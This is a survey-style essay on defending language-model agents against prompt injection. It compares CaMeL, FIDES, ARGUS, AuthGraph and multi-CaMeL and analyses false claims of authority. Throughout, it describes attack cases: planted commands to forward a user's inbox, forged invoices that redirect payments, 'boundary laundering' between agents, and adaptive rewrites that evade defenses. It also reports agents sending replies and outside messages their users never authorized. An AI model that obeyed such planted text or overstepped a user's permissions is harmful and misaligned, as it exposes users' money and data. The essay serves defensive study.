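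A voting defense needs several independent sources, and a tool often returns only one. The December bill, for example, is one file with one account number. If an attacker wrote that number, there is no other source to outvote it. Splitting the bill into smaller pieces wouldn't help, since only one piece would contain the number.

Many agent tasks also require combining information from several documents. An agent might find an invoice number in an email, look it up in a spreadsheet, and then search for the supplier's bank details. No single document contains the answer, so a model asked to answer from each one separately would mostly say "I don't know". Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that one passage could answer. They suggest breaking harder questions into simpler ones and voting on the answer to each, which might work for an agent if every step had several sources.

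Voting also happens too late to stop an action taken during a run. Suppose an agent reads ten web pages in ten separate runs, one page per run, each with access to email, and one page contains an instruction to forward the user's inbox. If the run that reads that page obeys, it sends the emails before the vote. The other nine runs can outvote its wrong answer, but they can't unsend the emails.

Developers could avoid this by giving the separate runs no tools and letting the agent act only on the result of the vote. RobustRAG's runs already work this way because they only write text. An instruction to forward the inbox could then spoil at most one run's answer. This protection comes from withholding the tools, though, and doesn't depend on the vote.

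A check against the model's own knowledge can reject the claim that Tim Cook runs OpenAI, but an instruction to forward an inbox contains no claim to check. TrustRAG might still remove that instruction as irrelevant to the question. It would be less likely to remove an instruction that fits the task, such as one to send the money to a new account when the user has asked for a refund.

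## Can tracking where data came from protect both goals and beliefs?

A model without tools can't send an email, whatever it reads. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and nine co-authors presented in 2025, builds an agent on this principle. One model reads outside text but has no tools, and a second model chooses the tool calls without seeing that text. CaMeL adds data-flow tracking: software labels each value with its source and checks the labels before making a tool call. Separating the two models protects the agent's goal. Protection against false values depends on the labels and the rules developers write for them, and those rules can block much of the agent's work.

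### CaMeL and a plumber's bill

The separation follows the Dual LLM pattern, which the developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL implements it with a planner and a reader. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay the bill in the plumber's latest email and then tell a roommate, Dana, that it is paid.

1. The planner sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, but not the email. It writes a short Python program, which in simplified form might be:

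```
email = latest_email(sender="plumber")
bill = ask_reader(email, "amount and account number")
send_money(to=bill.account, amount=bill.amount)
send_email(to="Dana", body="The plumber is paid.")
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels the text with its source.
3. The reader extracts an amount of $240 and an account number. The interpreter gives both values the email's label because they depend on the email.
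4. Before sending money, the interpreter checks a policy. One possible policy is that the account must come from the user or from a list of saved payees. This account came from an email, so the interpreter stops the payment.
5. Under a looser policy, the payment goes through. The interpreter then sends Dana the message, which contains nothing from the plumber's email.

Suppose an attacker has added a command to the email telling the agent to forward the user's inbox. The planner never receives the command, and the program contains no call that forwards anything. The reader does receive it but has no tools, so the separation limits the attack to planting false information, such as a wrong amount or account number.

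It does nothing about an email that gives a thief's account number. The reader extracts the number correctly, the program passes it on, and every step goes as planned. Only the policy in step 4 can prevent the payment. This fits Choi and colleagues' results, in which only CaMeL's strict version stopped all the forgeries.

A false value can also affect which steps the agent takes. If the user wants bills under $300 paid at once and larger ones held for approval, the program contains both branches, and the amount in the email determines which one runs. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. Branch steering doesn't break CaMeL's guarantee, which is only that outside text can't add steps to the program.

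The labels can also be wrong. Peters-Gill and colleagues report a criticism by Garby and others that CaMeL's interpreter misses some indirect influence. For example, a program might set "urgent" to "no" and change it only if an email mentions a deadline. If the email doesn't mention one, "urgent" can keep its trusted label even though its value depended on the email.

### How FIDES differs

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which also keeps untrusted text away from the planner. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) classes both systems as versions of the Dual LLM pattern. But FIDES chooses its steps one at a time instead of writing the whole program first, so it can base later steps on some of the results of earlier ones.

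FIDES gives each value two labels. The integrity label is trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and anything made from both kinds is untrusted:

T ⊔ U = U

where ⊔ means "combine the labels". The confidentiality label lists who may read the value. If Ana, Ben and Cleo may read one document and Ben, Cleo and Dev another, only Ben and Cleo may read a summary of both.

In an ordinary agent, these rules would quickly block most useful actions. One untrusted email would make the whole context untrusted, and a policy that allows payments only from a trusted context would then block every later payment. FIDES avoids this by replacing only the untrusted parts of a tool result with variable names. The planner can still read the trusted parts and pass a variable to a tool without seeing its contents.

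Sometimes the planner has to know something about the hidden text. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who wants the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. An isolated model reads the emails and answers yes or no, and the planner sees this answer. If it is yes, the planner has the isolated model extract the date and participants into a variable, then passes the variable to the calendar tool. A yes-or-no answer is only one bit, too little to carry an instruction, but both the answer and the hidden date can still be false.

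Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent with no policies, 21 against FIDES without policies, and none against FIDES with policies. The 21 succeeded because the planner could still open the hidden text.

The researchers gave FIDES one advantage by labeling a field untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. A developer wouldn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. The researchers also didn't count attacks that only altered text, without changing the agent's steps or leaking private data. Leaving these out is reasonable in a test of goal attacks, but it misses some of the harm planted facts can do. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an email could still make the isolated model write an empty summary. A stricter policy could require trusted values in every argument, but the agent could then never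 send a summary of untrusted emails.

### What a source label leaves out

In the refund dispute, a label can show that $1,074.99 came from the buyer's evidence file, but not whether the amount is correct or whether buyers have the right to set refunds.

A developer can supply the missing rule, such as requiring refund amounts to come from the order record. This rule works equally well against a planted command and a planted fact, since in both cases the label shows that the amount came from somewhere else. But each kind of decision needs its own rule, written by someone who knows which record to rely on. A general rule against untrusted values is easier to write, but it would block the plumber's real account number along with the thief's, because both came from an email. It would also accept a false entry in a trusted record.

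No rule about sources helps when the user has told the agent to act on what an outside document says. The December bill has the same source label whether its account number is genuine or forged.

### ARGUS and the evidence for an action

ARGUS, the defense that Weng and colleagues designed, keeps a graph of everything the agent has read and done, with arrows showing what led to what. The graph starts with the system prompt and the user's request, which ARGUS treats as safe. A model also derives three limits from the request to keep the agent within the user's task.

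Each time the agent reads something, a model divides the text into passages and marks each one benign or anomalous. In one example, a bill contains a note demanding a service charge, payable to a second account, "per compliance policy". The agent has never looked up such a policy, so the claim has no support and ARGUS marks it anomalous. The same claim could count as benign if the task had led the agent to the real policy and the policy supported it.

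Before any action that changes something, such as a payment, ARGUS traces each of the action's arguments back to the passages that support it. If any of those passages are anomalous, another model checks whether the benign passages alone justify the same value. Finally, ARGUS checks the action against the three limits. If it blocks the action, it gives the agent a hint, such as to verify the payee, and the agent can try again.

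ARGUS can therefore reject one claim in a document and use the rest, which a label on the whole document can't do. However, its protection depends mostly on a language model's judgment. When Weng and colleagues removed the step that marks passages, the attack success rate on AgentLure rose from 3.8% to 25.0%, nearly as high as with no defense. Blocking an attack also didn't always mean that the agent completed the user's task. Under attack, agents with ARGUS completed 34.1% of user tasks, compared with 38.4% for undefended agents.

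In a further test, every attack in AgentLure was rewritten with full knowledge of ARGUS and a record of why the original had failed. The overall success rate rose only to 5.9%, but it rose from 2.5% to 15.0% for attacks hidden in messages between agents. Such messages normally make claims about what the user wants, so a false claim doesn't stand out. The test used only one final rewrite of each attack, so a more persistent attacker might do better.

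One rewritten attack got past ARGUS with a forged invoice. The invoice was the only evidence of which account to pay, so ARGUS found a consistent chain of support for sending the money to the attacker. Weng and colleagues suggest adding signed records, checks on who issued a document, and comparisons between records.

### AuthGraph and the right source for each value

Before the agent reads anything, AuthGraph decides which source may supply each value. In *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) give the example of a user who wants a flight and a hotel for a conference. A hotel listing contains planted text telling the agent to book a particular flight code. The genuine flight codes also come from outside the user's request, so a simple division into trusted and untrusted data wouldn't separate them from the planted one.

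AuthGraph's planner receives only the user's request and the list of tools. It lists the expected tool calls and, for each sensitive argument, the allowed sources of its value. These can be the user's words, a named tool's results, or a conclusion the agent draws from those results. Here, the flight code must come from the flight search. This is close to the authority-based definition of an attack, because it authorizes each source to set only certain values.

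A second graph records what the agent did, and a checker compares the two graphs. While planned steps remain, a model judges whether an unexpected call is a harmless extra step. Once the plan has run out, the checker blocks any unplanned tool. The checker also looks for each sensitive value in the original text of its permitted source. The planted flight code fails this check because it appears in the hotel results but not in the flight results. If later steps depend on what the agent finds, the planner can extend the plan, but only with tools it listed in advance.

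On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AuthGraph cut the attack success rate from 40% to 1%. Without the check on argument sources, the rate was 18%.

These results may not carry over to planted facts. If the checker can't find an exact match for a value, a language model decides whether to accept it. Under the published instructions, this model should reject a value only if it can quote an injected instruction demanding it, not because it can't trace the value. A false statement contains no such instruction, so a model that followed these rules would accept a value taken from it. AgentDojo's attacks are planted instructions, so they don't show how often this would happen.

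Wang and colleagues also exclude attacks on the permitted source. Suppose a user asks the agent to invite Alice to a software project and says that her details are in a certain folder. If an attacker has replaced Alice's address there, the agent invites the attacker. The tools and sources are the same as in an honest run, so AuthGraph can't detect the attack. Wang and colleagues argue that the agent hasn't exceeded its authority, because the user chose to trust the folder. That may be a fair way to assign responsibility, but the attacker still gets access to the project.

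Comparing a value with earlier ones could catch some of these cases. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) learns from an agent's past runs which sources normally supply each argument. It automatically approves an ambiguous tool call only if the call's sensitive values have appeared before and come from trusted sources. Otherwise, a language model compares the call with the user's request. Comparing values with earlier ones would flag a replaced account number, but it would also flag the account number of a plumber the user had never hired before.

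### Tasks that need a stranger's instructions

AgentDojo makes plan-based defenses look more practical than they are. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. They built a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require this, covering shopping, software projects on GitHub and everyday errands. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's. Each requires the agent to follow at least one legitimate third-party instruction, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first, so an agent that ignores all outside instructions can't finish.

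Wang and colleagues ran several defenses on both benchmarks. The agents used GPT-4o, except in the SecAlign row, where the defense is itself a specially trained model.

| Defense | AgentDojo: attack success rate | AgentDojo: utility | AgentDyn: attack success rate | AgentDyn: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 79% | 39% | 53% |
| Tool filter | 6% | 66% | 8% | 5% |
| Progent | 2% | 76% | 2% | 7% |
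| DRIFT | 2% | 70% | 1% | 30% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| SecAlign | 2% | 76% | 9% | 55% |
| AuthGraph | 1% | 76% | 2% | 51% |

In their own tests, Li and colleagues found that CaMeL completed no AgentDyn tasks with any of four models. They attribute this to CaMeL writing its program in advance, which means the program can't include steps that become necessary only after the agent has opened a page. CaMeL's perfect security score on AgentDyn is therefore little evidence that it resists attacks, since an agent that can't complete the user's tasks probably can't carry out an attacker's instructions either.

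Missing details in the request don't fully explain the failure. Ma and colleagues found that the user's request leaves actions open in 12 of the same 60 tasks, leaves only argument values open in 30, and is fully specified in 18. CaMeL failed those 18 too, probably because they also involve steps the user wouldn't think to mention, such as entering a code that arrives by email. Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of their own AgentDyn tests because it would have needed extensive policies for each environment.

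AuthGraph did much better because it can extend its plan during a run. But its AgentDyn results exclude two attacks it missed, in which the user had told the agent to rely on the source that the attacker changed. Wang and colleagues estimate that about 40% of AgentDyn's tasks involve this kind of delegated trust. AuthGraph also reduced utility more with a weaker model, lowering GPT-4o-mini's utility on AgentDyn from 50% to 37%.

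### Losing the labels between agents

Source labels also have to stay attached to data when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this with a coordinating agent that delegates to a database agent and a messaging agent. Each agent used CaMeL with GPT-5.2. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. An attacker had planted a command in the database to also email the data to an outsider.

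The database agent and the coordinator both kept the planted text away from their planners. But the coordinator's program pasted the summary, including the command, into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as its user's words, so its planner read the command and wrote a program that emailed the applicants' data to the outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another.

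The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each request that one agent sends another into a written instruction and a set of variables, which keep their labels. The interpreter keeps anything from a tool result out of the instruction, and the receiving planner can't see what the variables contain.

They then divided AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents and ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9% with no defense, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. With no defense, 36.1% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 but none succeeded against GPT-5.5, so these attacks can't show whether GPT-5.5 needs either version of CaMeL.

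The experiment used no security policies, so it tested only the protection of goals. A false account number would have passed through multi-CaMeL's variables as easily as a true one.

Hiding data from the planner may make some false beliefs harder to notice. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, when an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates, it sometimes returned data for a similar machine or a nearby period instead. The program that used the data was written before the data came back, so it could carry on without detecting the substitution. No attacker was involved, but someone who planted plausible data about the wrong machine could exploit the same weakness.

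### Why CaMeL's utility varies so much

CaMeL's utility was 53% in Wang and colleagues' AgentDojo test and zero on AgentDyn. It was 36.5% with strict policies in Choi and colleagues' test and 13.3% in Zhang and colleagues' disputes. The experiments used different models and settings, so no single cause explains the range.

The causes are easier to identify with FIDES because Costa and colleagues measured it with and without policies on the same tasks. They also counted the data-dependent tasks, where the right tool calls or answer depend on something the agent must read first.

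| AgentDojo environment | Data-dependent tasks | Utility: ordinary agent | Utility: FIDES, no policies | Utility: FIDES, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 5.0% | 75.0% | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 70.0% | 50.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 43.8% | 98.8% | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 42.9% | 93.3% | 63.8% | 47.6% |

Utility fell by a total of 16 percentage points in the office environment and about 46 in banking and Slack, where far more tasks are data-dependent. In every environment, hiding text from the planner lowered utility more than enforcing the policies did. In banking, for instance, hiding text lowered it by about 34 points, and enforcing the policies lowered it by another 12.5.

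Much of the loss from hiding text came from GPT-4o's difficulty working with variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, the average loss without policies fell from about 24 points to about 6. Peters-Gill and colleagues saw a similar pattern with CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, giving each agent CaMeL without policies lowered task success by 21.6 points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered those two models' success by less than one additional point. Tool descriptions also matter because they have to specify the format of results that the planner never receives. The researchers had to add this information before CaMeL worked reasonably well.

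Policies cause a different kind of loss, which depends on how many values the agent has to look up during the run. CaMeL can easily write a program for the December bill, since the task is always to read a file and send a payment. But the amount and the account number both come from the file, so a policy that forbids untrusted values in payments blocks the task every time. If the user had typed both values into the request, the same policy would have allowed the payment. Zhang and colleagues' disputes also require the agent to look up the decisive values, which probably contributed to CaMeL's low utility on them.

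A better model can't recover this loss. Costa and colleagues examined the tasks that FIDES failed and found that most of the failures were intended. Many of the banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies were meant to prevent.

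## Can an agent tell a false claim of authority from a true one?

Suppose a finance officer asks an agent to go through the inbox and pay every travel refund that a department head has approved. One sender requests $600 and claims that a department head has approved it. If the claim is false and the agent believes it, the agent will make a wrong payment while still pursuing the goal the officer gave it.

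Claims like this already appear in attacks on commercial products. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) includes an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. The email gives instructions and also claims that the user's assistant has full authorization to retrieve and process employee profiles. The attack worked 50% of the time in testing.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, use a similar refund email to argue that separating instructions from data isn't enough. An agent that believes the claim may pay a thief, but one that ignores what emails say will refuse refunds that the department head did approve. The second failure may not show up in benchmarks. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats* (2026), a survey, found that many defenses appear effective because they suppress outside text,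 but fail on tasks that depend on it.

### Contextual integrity

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian base their analysis on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on both the information and the norms of the setting. For example, a patient can properly tell a doctor about an illness, but the doctor would normally be wrong to tell the patient's employer.

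Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply each norm's five parameters to an agent's actions. The last column of the table gives examples of how a false value for each parameter could make a wrong refund look right.

| Parameter | What the agent has to determine | False value |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who is making the request | An outsider poses as an employee |
| Receiver | Who will get the money or information | The email presents a thief's account as the employee's |
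| Subject | Whose data or interests are involved | An employee claims a colleague's trip as their own |
| Information type | What action or transfer the email is requesting | The email presents a new payment as a correction to an old one |
| Transmission principle | Under what authority the agent may act | The email says the department head has approved the refund |

All five are false beliefs in the sense used so far, because the agent still wants to pay only approved refunds. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also treat ordinary planted commands, such as text that tells a model to ignore its previous instructions, as false claims to authority. That description covers both goal attacks and belief attacks, but it doesn't show that they work the same way inside the model. A model might obey a command without forming any view about who has the right to give it.

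### Emails that differ in one clause

To test how agents handle such claims, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had a language model write 4,200 pairs of professional emails. The bodies of the two emails in each pair differ in only one clause. One email contains a claim that the assistant already has permission to act, for example under a company policy. The other has a neutral request in its place, such as a statement that an automated reply would be fine.

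Meta's two Prompt Guard classifiers barely distinguished between these emails, with AUROC scores of 0.43 for the older classifier and 0.59 for the newer one. A score below 0.5 means that the older classifier gave the neutral email a higher suspicion score slightly more than half the time.

Neither classifier received the user's request, and a clause that is false at one company could be true at another. The low scores therefore show how little a detector can determine about permission from the email alone, and aren't evidence that Meta trained the classifiers badly.

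The researchers then gave the emails to agents that could send replies. In half of the tests the user asked only for something like a summary, so the agent shouldn't have replied. In the other half the user asked for replies. The researchers compared Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign, a version of the same model with extra training to ignore planted commands. The table shows how often each model sent a reply.

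| Model | No reply requested: neutral email | No reply requested: email claims authority | Reply requested: neutral email | Reply requested: email claims authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| SecAlign | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

SecAlign sent unauthorized replies more often than the original model whether or not an email claimed authority. When an email falsely claimed authority, SecAlign replied 88.2% of the time and the original model 54.0%. On neutral emails, SecAlign's rate was also about 35 points higher. The false claim added only 3 points for SecAlign and 4 for the original model, so SecAlign doesn't seem more susceptible to false claims of authority.

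Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that SecAlign may have been trained for a simpler situation than their test, in which the agent is allowed to act on some emails but not others. Their system prompt probably raised the rates too, because it told the agent to send email directly when appropriate and not to ask the user first.

SecAlign was also worse at warning the user. Neither model sent anything when given about 4,300 emails containing injections that people had written for an earlier competition. But when asked to flag suspicious content, the original model flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign flagged only 54.6%.

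Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, almost never fell for the original emails. But when a second copy of the model played the attacker and could rewrite the email after each failure, the first copy sent unauthorized replies in nearly every scenario.

### Past requests and mixed requests

Agents also exceed their authority when nobody is trying to deceive them. In 300 further scenarios, a user let the agent handle one kind of request from a particular person, without saying what the permission excluded. That person later asked for something the permission didn't cover. The table shows how often three models carried out this request, with no earlier requests from that person and after 1 to 10 legitimate ones.

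| Model | No history | With history |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% |

The models carried out more than 90% of legitimate requests with or without a history of past requests, so the history didn't simply make them more reluctant to act. Past requests seem to show an agent what the user's permission normally covers. But Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that an attacker who can shape the early requests can change what looks normal later.

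In another 100 scenarios, a colleague made two requests of the agent in one email thread. The user had authorized the first, such as updating a tracker, but not the second, which was to send a message to someone outside the company. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added a sentence saying that outside communication needed their approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. Users who delegate casually may not think to add that sentence.

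### The impossibility argument

In the paired emails, the user's request alone determined the right answer, so an agent that replied only when the user asked it to would have made no mistakes. The refund email is harder because the user has told the agent to rely on the department head's approval, and the only evidence of that approval is the email itself.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed policy can prevent every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests. Their argument is informal, but they prove a narrower version of it. It has four premises:

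1. Whether an action is appropriate sometimes depends on a claim, such as that the department head has approved a refund.
2. The agent can't verify the claim before it has to decide.
3. An attacker can make everything the agent observes look the same when the claim is false as when it is true.
4. An agent that observes the same things acts with the same probability.

Let p be the probability that the agent pays after reading the email. If the approval is false, the agent wrongly pays with probability p. If it is real, the agent wrongly refuses with probability 1 − p. Whatever the policy,

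p + (1 − p) = 1

so at least one of the two error rates is 50% or more. An agent that pays 30% of the time falls for 30% of the false claims and refuses 70% of the true ones. Greater intelligence doesn't help, because nothing the agent can observe distinguishes the two cases. A human clerk who had only the email would be in the same position.

The proof doesn't show how often agents face such cases, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge. It requires the second and third premises to hold at the same time, and either can fail. If an attacker gets the department head's name wrong, the email differs from the genuine one, and the agent may notice. If the agent can look up the approval, it observes different things when the claim is true and when it is false. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect unverifiable claims to become more common as agents become more autonomous, but companies can influence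 this by deciding what their agents can check.

They also argue that an attacker can persuade the agent that an action is legitimate without changing any of the five parameters. In their example, an email asks the agent to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave. This case still depends on whether a factual claim is true, so it fits the same four premises. Disagreement over the norm itself is a separate problem, because the proof takes the correct norm as given.

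Even where all the premises hold, the two errors rarely cost the same. Suppose that paying a false refund costs the company $600 and that wrongly refusing a true one costs $30 in staff time. If q is the share of such claims that are false, paying them all is cheaper than refusing them all when

600q < 30(1 − q)

which means when q is below about 4.8%. (The figures are only for illustration.) A company could reasonably accept some fraud on these terms, as many already do with human staff. But the share of false claims won't stay fixed. Once attackers learn that the agent pays, they have a reason to send more of them.

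Siu and colleagues, who argued that nobody can recognize an attack from the requested action alone, are more optimistic about using context. They want an agent to check four things at every step:

- whether the source of a command has the right to give it
- whether the agent's overall task is authorized
- whether the next action serves that task
- whether information stays within its permitted boundaries

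In one example, a web page says that an authorized administrator wants the agent to delete stored data. The agent should refuse because the page isn't an authenticated source, whatever it claims.

That rule works well for commands, but an agent that applied it strictly to the refund email would also reject a genuine approval that an employee had passed on. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) list what a perfect checker would need to know, including which inputs led to an action and where they came from. They accept that nobody may be able to build one. Their account of what an agent should verify is compatible with the work of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, who describe what happens when it can't.

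### Ways to verify an approval

The agent could look up the refund in an approval system that only department heads can write to. If the refund isn't there, the agent doesn't pay, however convincing the email is. *AGATE* (2026), which describes a defense that checks an agent's actions as it runs, likewise distinguishes reading a claim of approval from holding an authorization that software can check. In one test where the operator hadn't declared any permitted tools, AGATE denied 11 requests, including one to use a refund tool. The denial didn't depend on what the agent believed, but AGATE would have denied a genuine refund too, so a system like this is useful only if real approvals are on record.

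The main drawback is that department heads who now approve refunds by phone or in passing would have to enter each approval in the record, and the agent would refuse true claims until they did. The agent also can't use the record to check claims that nobody enters, such as that a client is about to leave, and the record doesn't help if someone has deceived a department head into approving a false expense.

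The result of a check also has to stay attached to the claim. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) found that ordinary summarizers and memory systems sometimes drop the note that a claim is unverified, even with no attacker involved. Models that monitor other agents then approve risky actions more often, though they take the note into account when it is present. Source labels like CaMeL's could preserve this information if software, rather than a model, passed them along with the claim.

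**Signed approvals.** A department head could sign an approval with a digital signature, a code computed from the message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and changing $60 to $600 in the approval makes the check fail. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026) propose similar signatures for the prompts that pass between agents. They also propose a chained record of the context, in which changes to earlier entries can be detected. Rajagopalan works for a security company, MACAW Security.

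Unlike a lookup, a signature can stay with an email when it is forwarded. But the company has to issue keys, protect them, and cancel them when people leave, and outside suppliers may have none. A valid signature shows that the key's holder approved the text, but not that the holder had the right to do so or that the trip took place. The approval also has to name the refund it covers and expire after use, or an attacker could attach an old approval to a new request.

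**Asking the user.** The agent can stop and ask the finance officer whether to pay. This needs no new infrastructure and can cover claims that appear in no record. OpenAI uses this method in ChatGPT, where software tries to detect when the agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. The software then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer.

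People are slow, however, and they get tired. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) notes that attackers can also flood them with requests. If an agent asks about every refund, the officer may soon approve them all without reading. The officer also may not know whether the department head agreed, and would have to ask. And if the agent has already accepted the false claim, it may ask a misleading question. In Choi and colleagues' demonstrations, coding agents asked for permission but gave explanations based on the forged data. The agent's question should therefore show where the claimed approval came from.

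### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so its software caps how much each customer can receive. The cap works even if nobody knows which customers are lying.

In the refund case, a $200 limit on automatic payments would stop the $600 claim. It would also delay every true claim above $200, and a thief who asked for $190 would still get paid. A second limit, on each person's total, would stop one thief from doing this repeatedly, but several thieves could still each do it once. These limits reduce the loss from false claims, but they don't help the agent tell which claims are true.

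Some researchers want to rely mainly on limits like these. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) takes Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument as a reason not to rely on the model's compliance, and favors permissions that software enforces whatever the model believes. *aiAuthZ* (2026) does this with a separate program that checks each tool call against the permissions of a verified user. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, *aiAuthZ* blocked all seven calls that would have served the attacker, a small sample, but it also blocked one legitimate payment to a new recipient.

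The check may be less useful for a false approval. The finance officer has permission to pay refunds, so an agent that pays the $600 is still acting within the officer's authority. *Bounded Agents* (2026) acknowledges a similar gap in its design, which limits the types of action an agent may take and how it may combine them. The design can prevent an agent from reading private files and then emailing them, but it doesn't check whether the amount or recipient of a permitted payment is correct.

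### Can anyone fully solve prompt injection?

Most official statements from late 2025 onward say that an agent cannot tell a false claim of authority from a true one. In December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called prompt injection a "residual risk" that no product can fully remove, The Record reported. He recommends managing it through design and operation, which might include limiting what organizations use these systems for. The same month, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser*. OpenAI compared it to scams aimed at people and said it was optimistic that finding and fixing attacks quickly would continue to reduce the real-world risk.

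By March 2026, OpenAI's description of the problem was much closer to Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's. It wrote that filters usually miss fully developed attacks because detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie, often "without necessary context". It still expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person would, but says such a model won't always be feasible or affordable to use.

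These statements rest on two different reasons for pessimism. David C's reason is that a language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. Ye and colleagues, whose work on role confusion is quoted in Schneier on Security's *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection* (2026), likewise expect an endless "whack-a-mole game" unless models learn to perceive roles properly. Better models or new designs could in principle remove that obstacle, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's reason would remain. A model that perceived roles perfectly would recognize that the claim of approval came from an email, but that wouldn't establish whether the department head had approved the refund.
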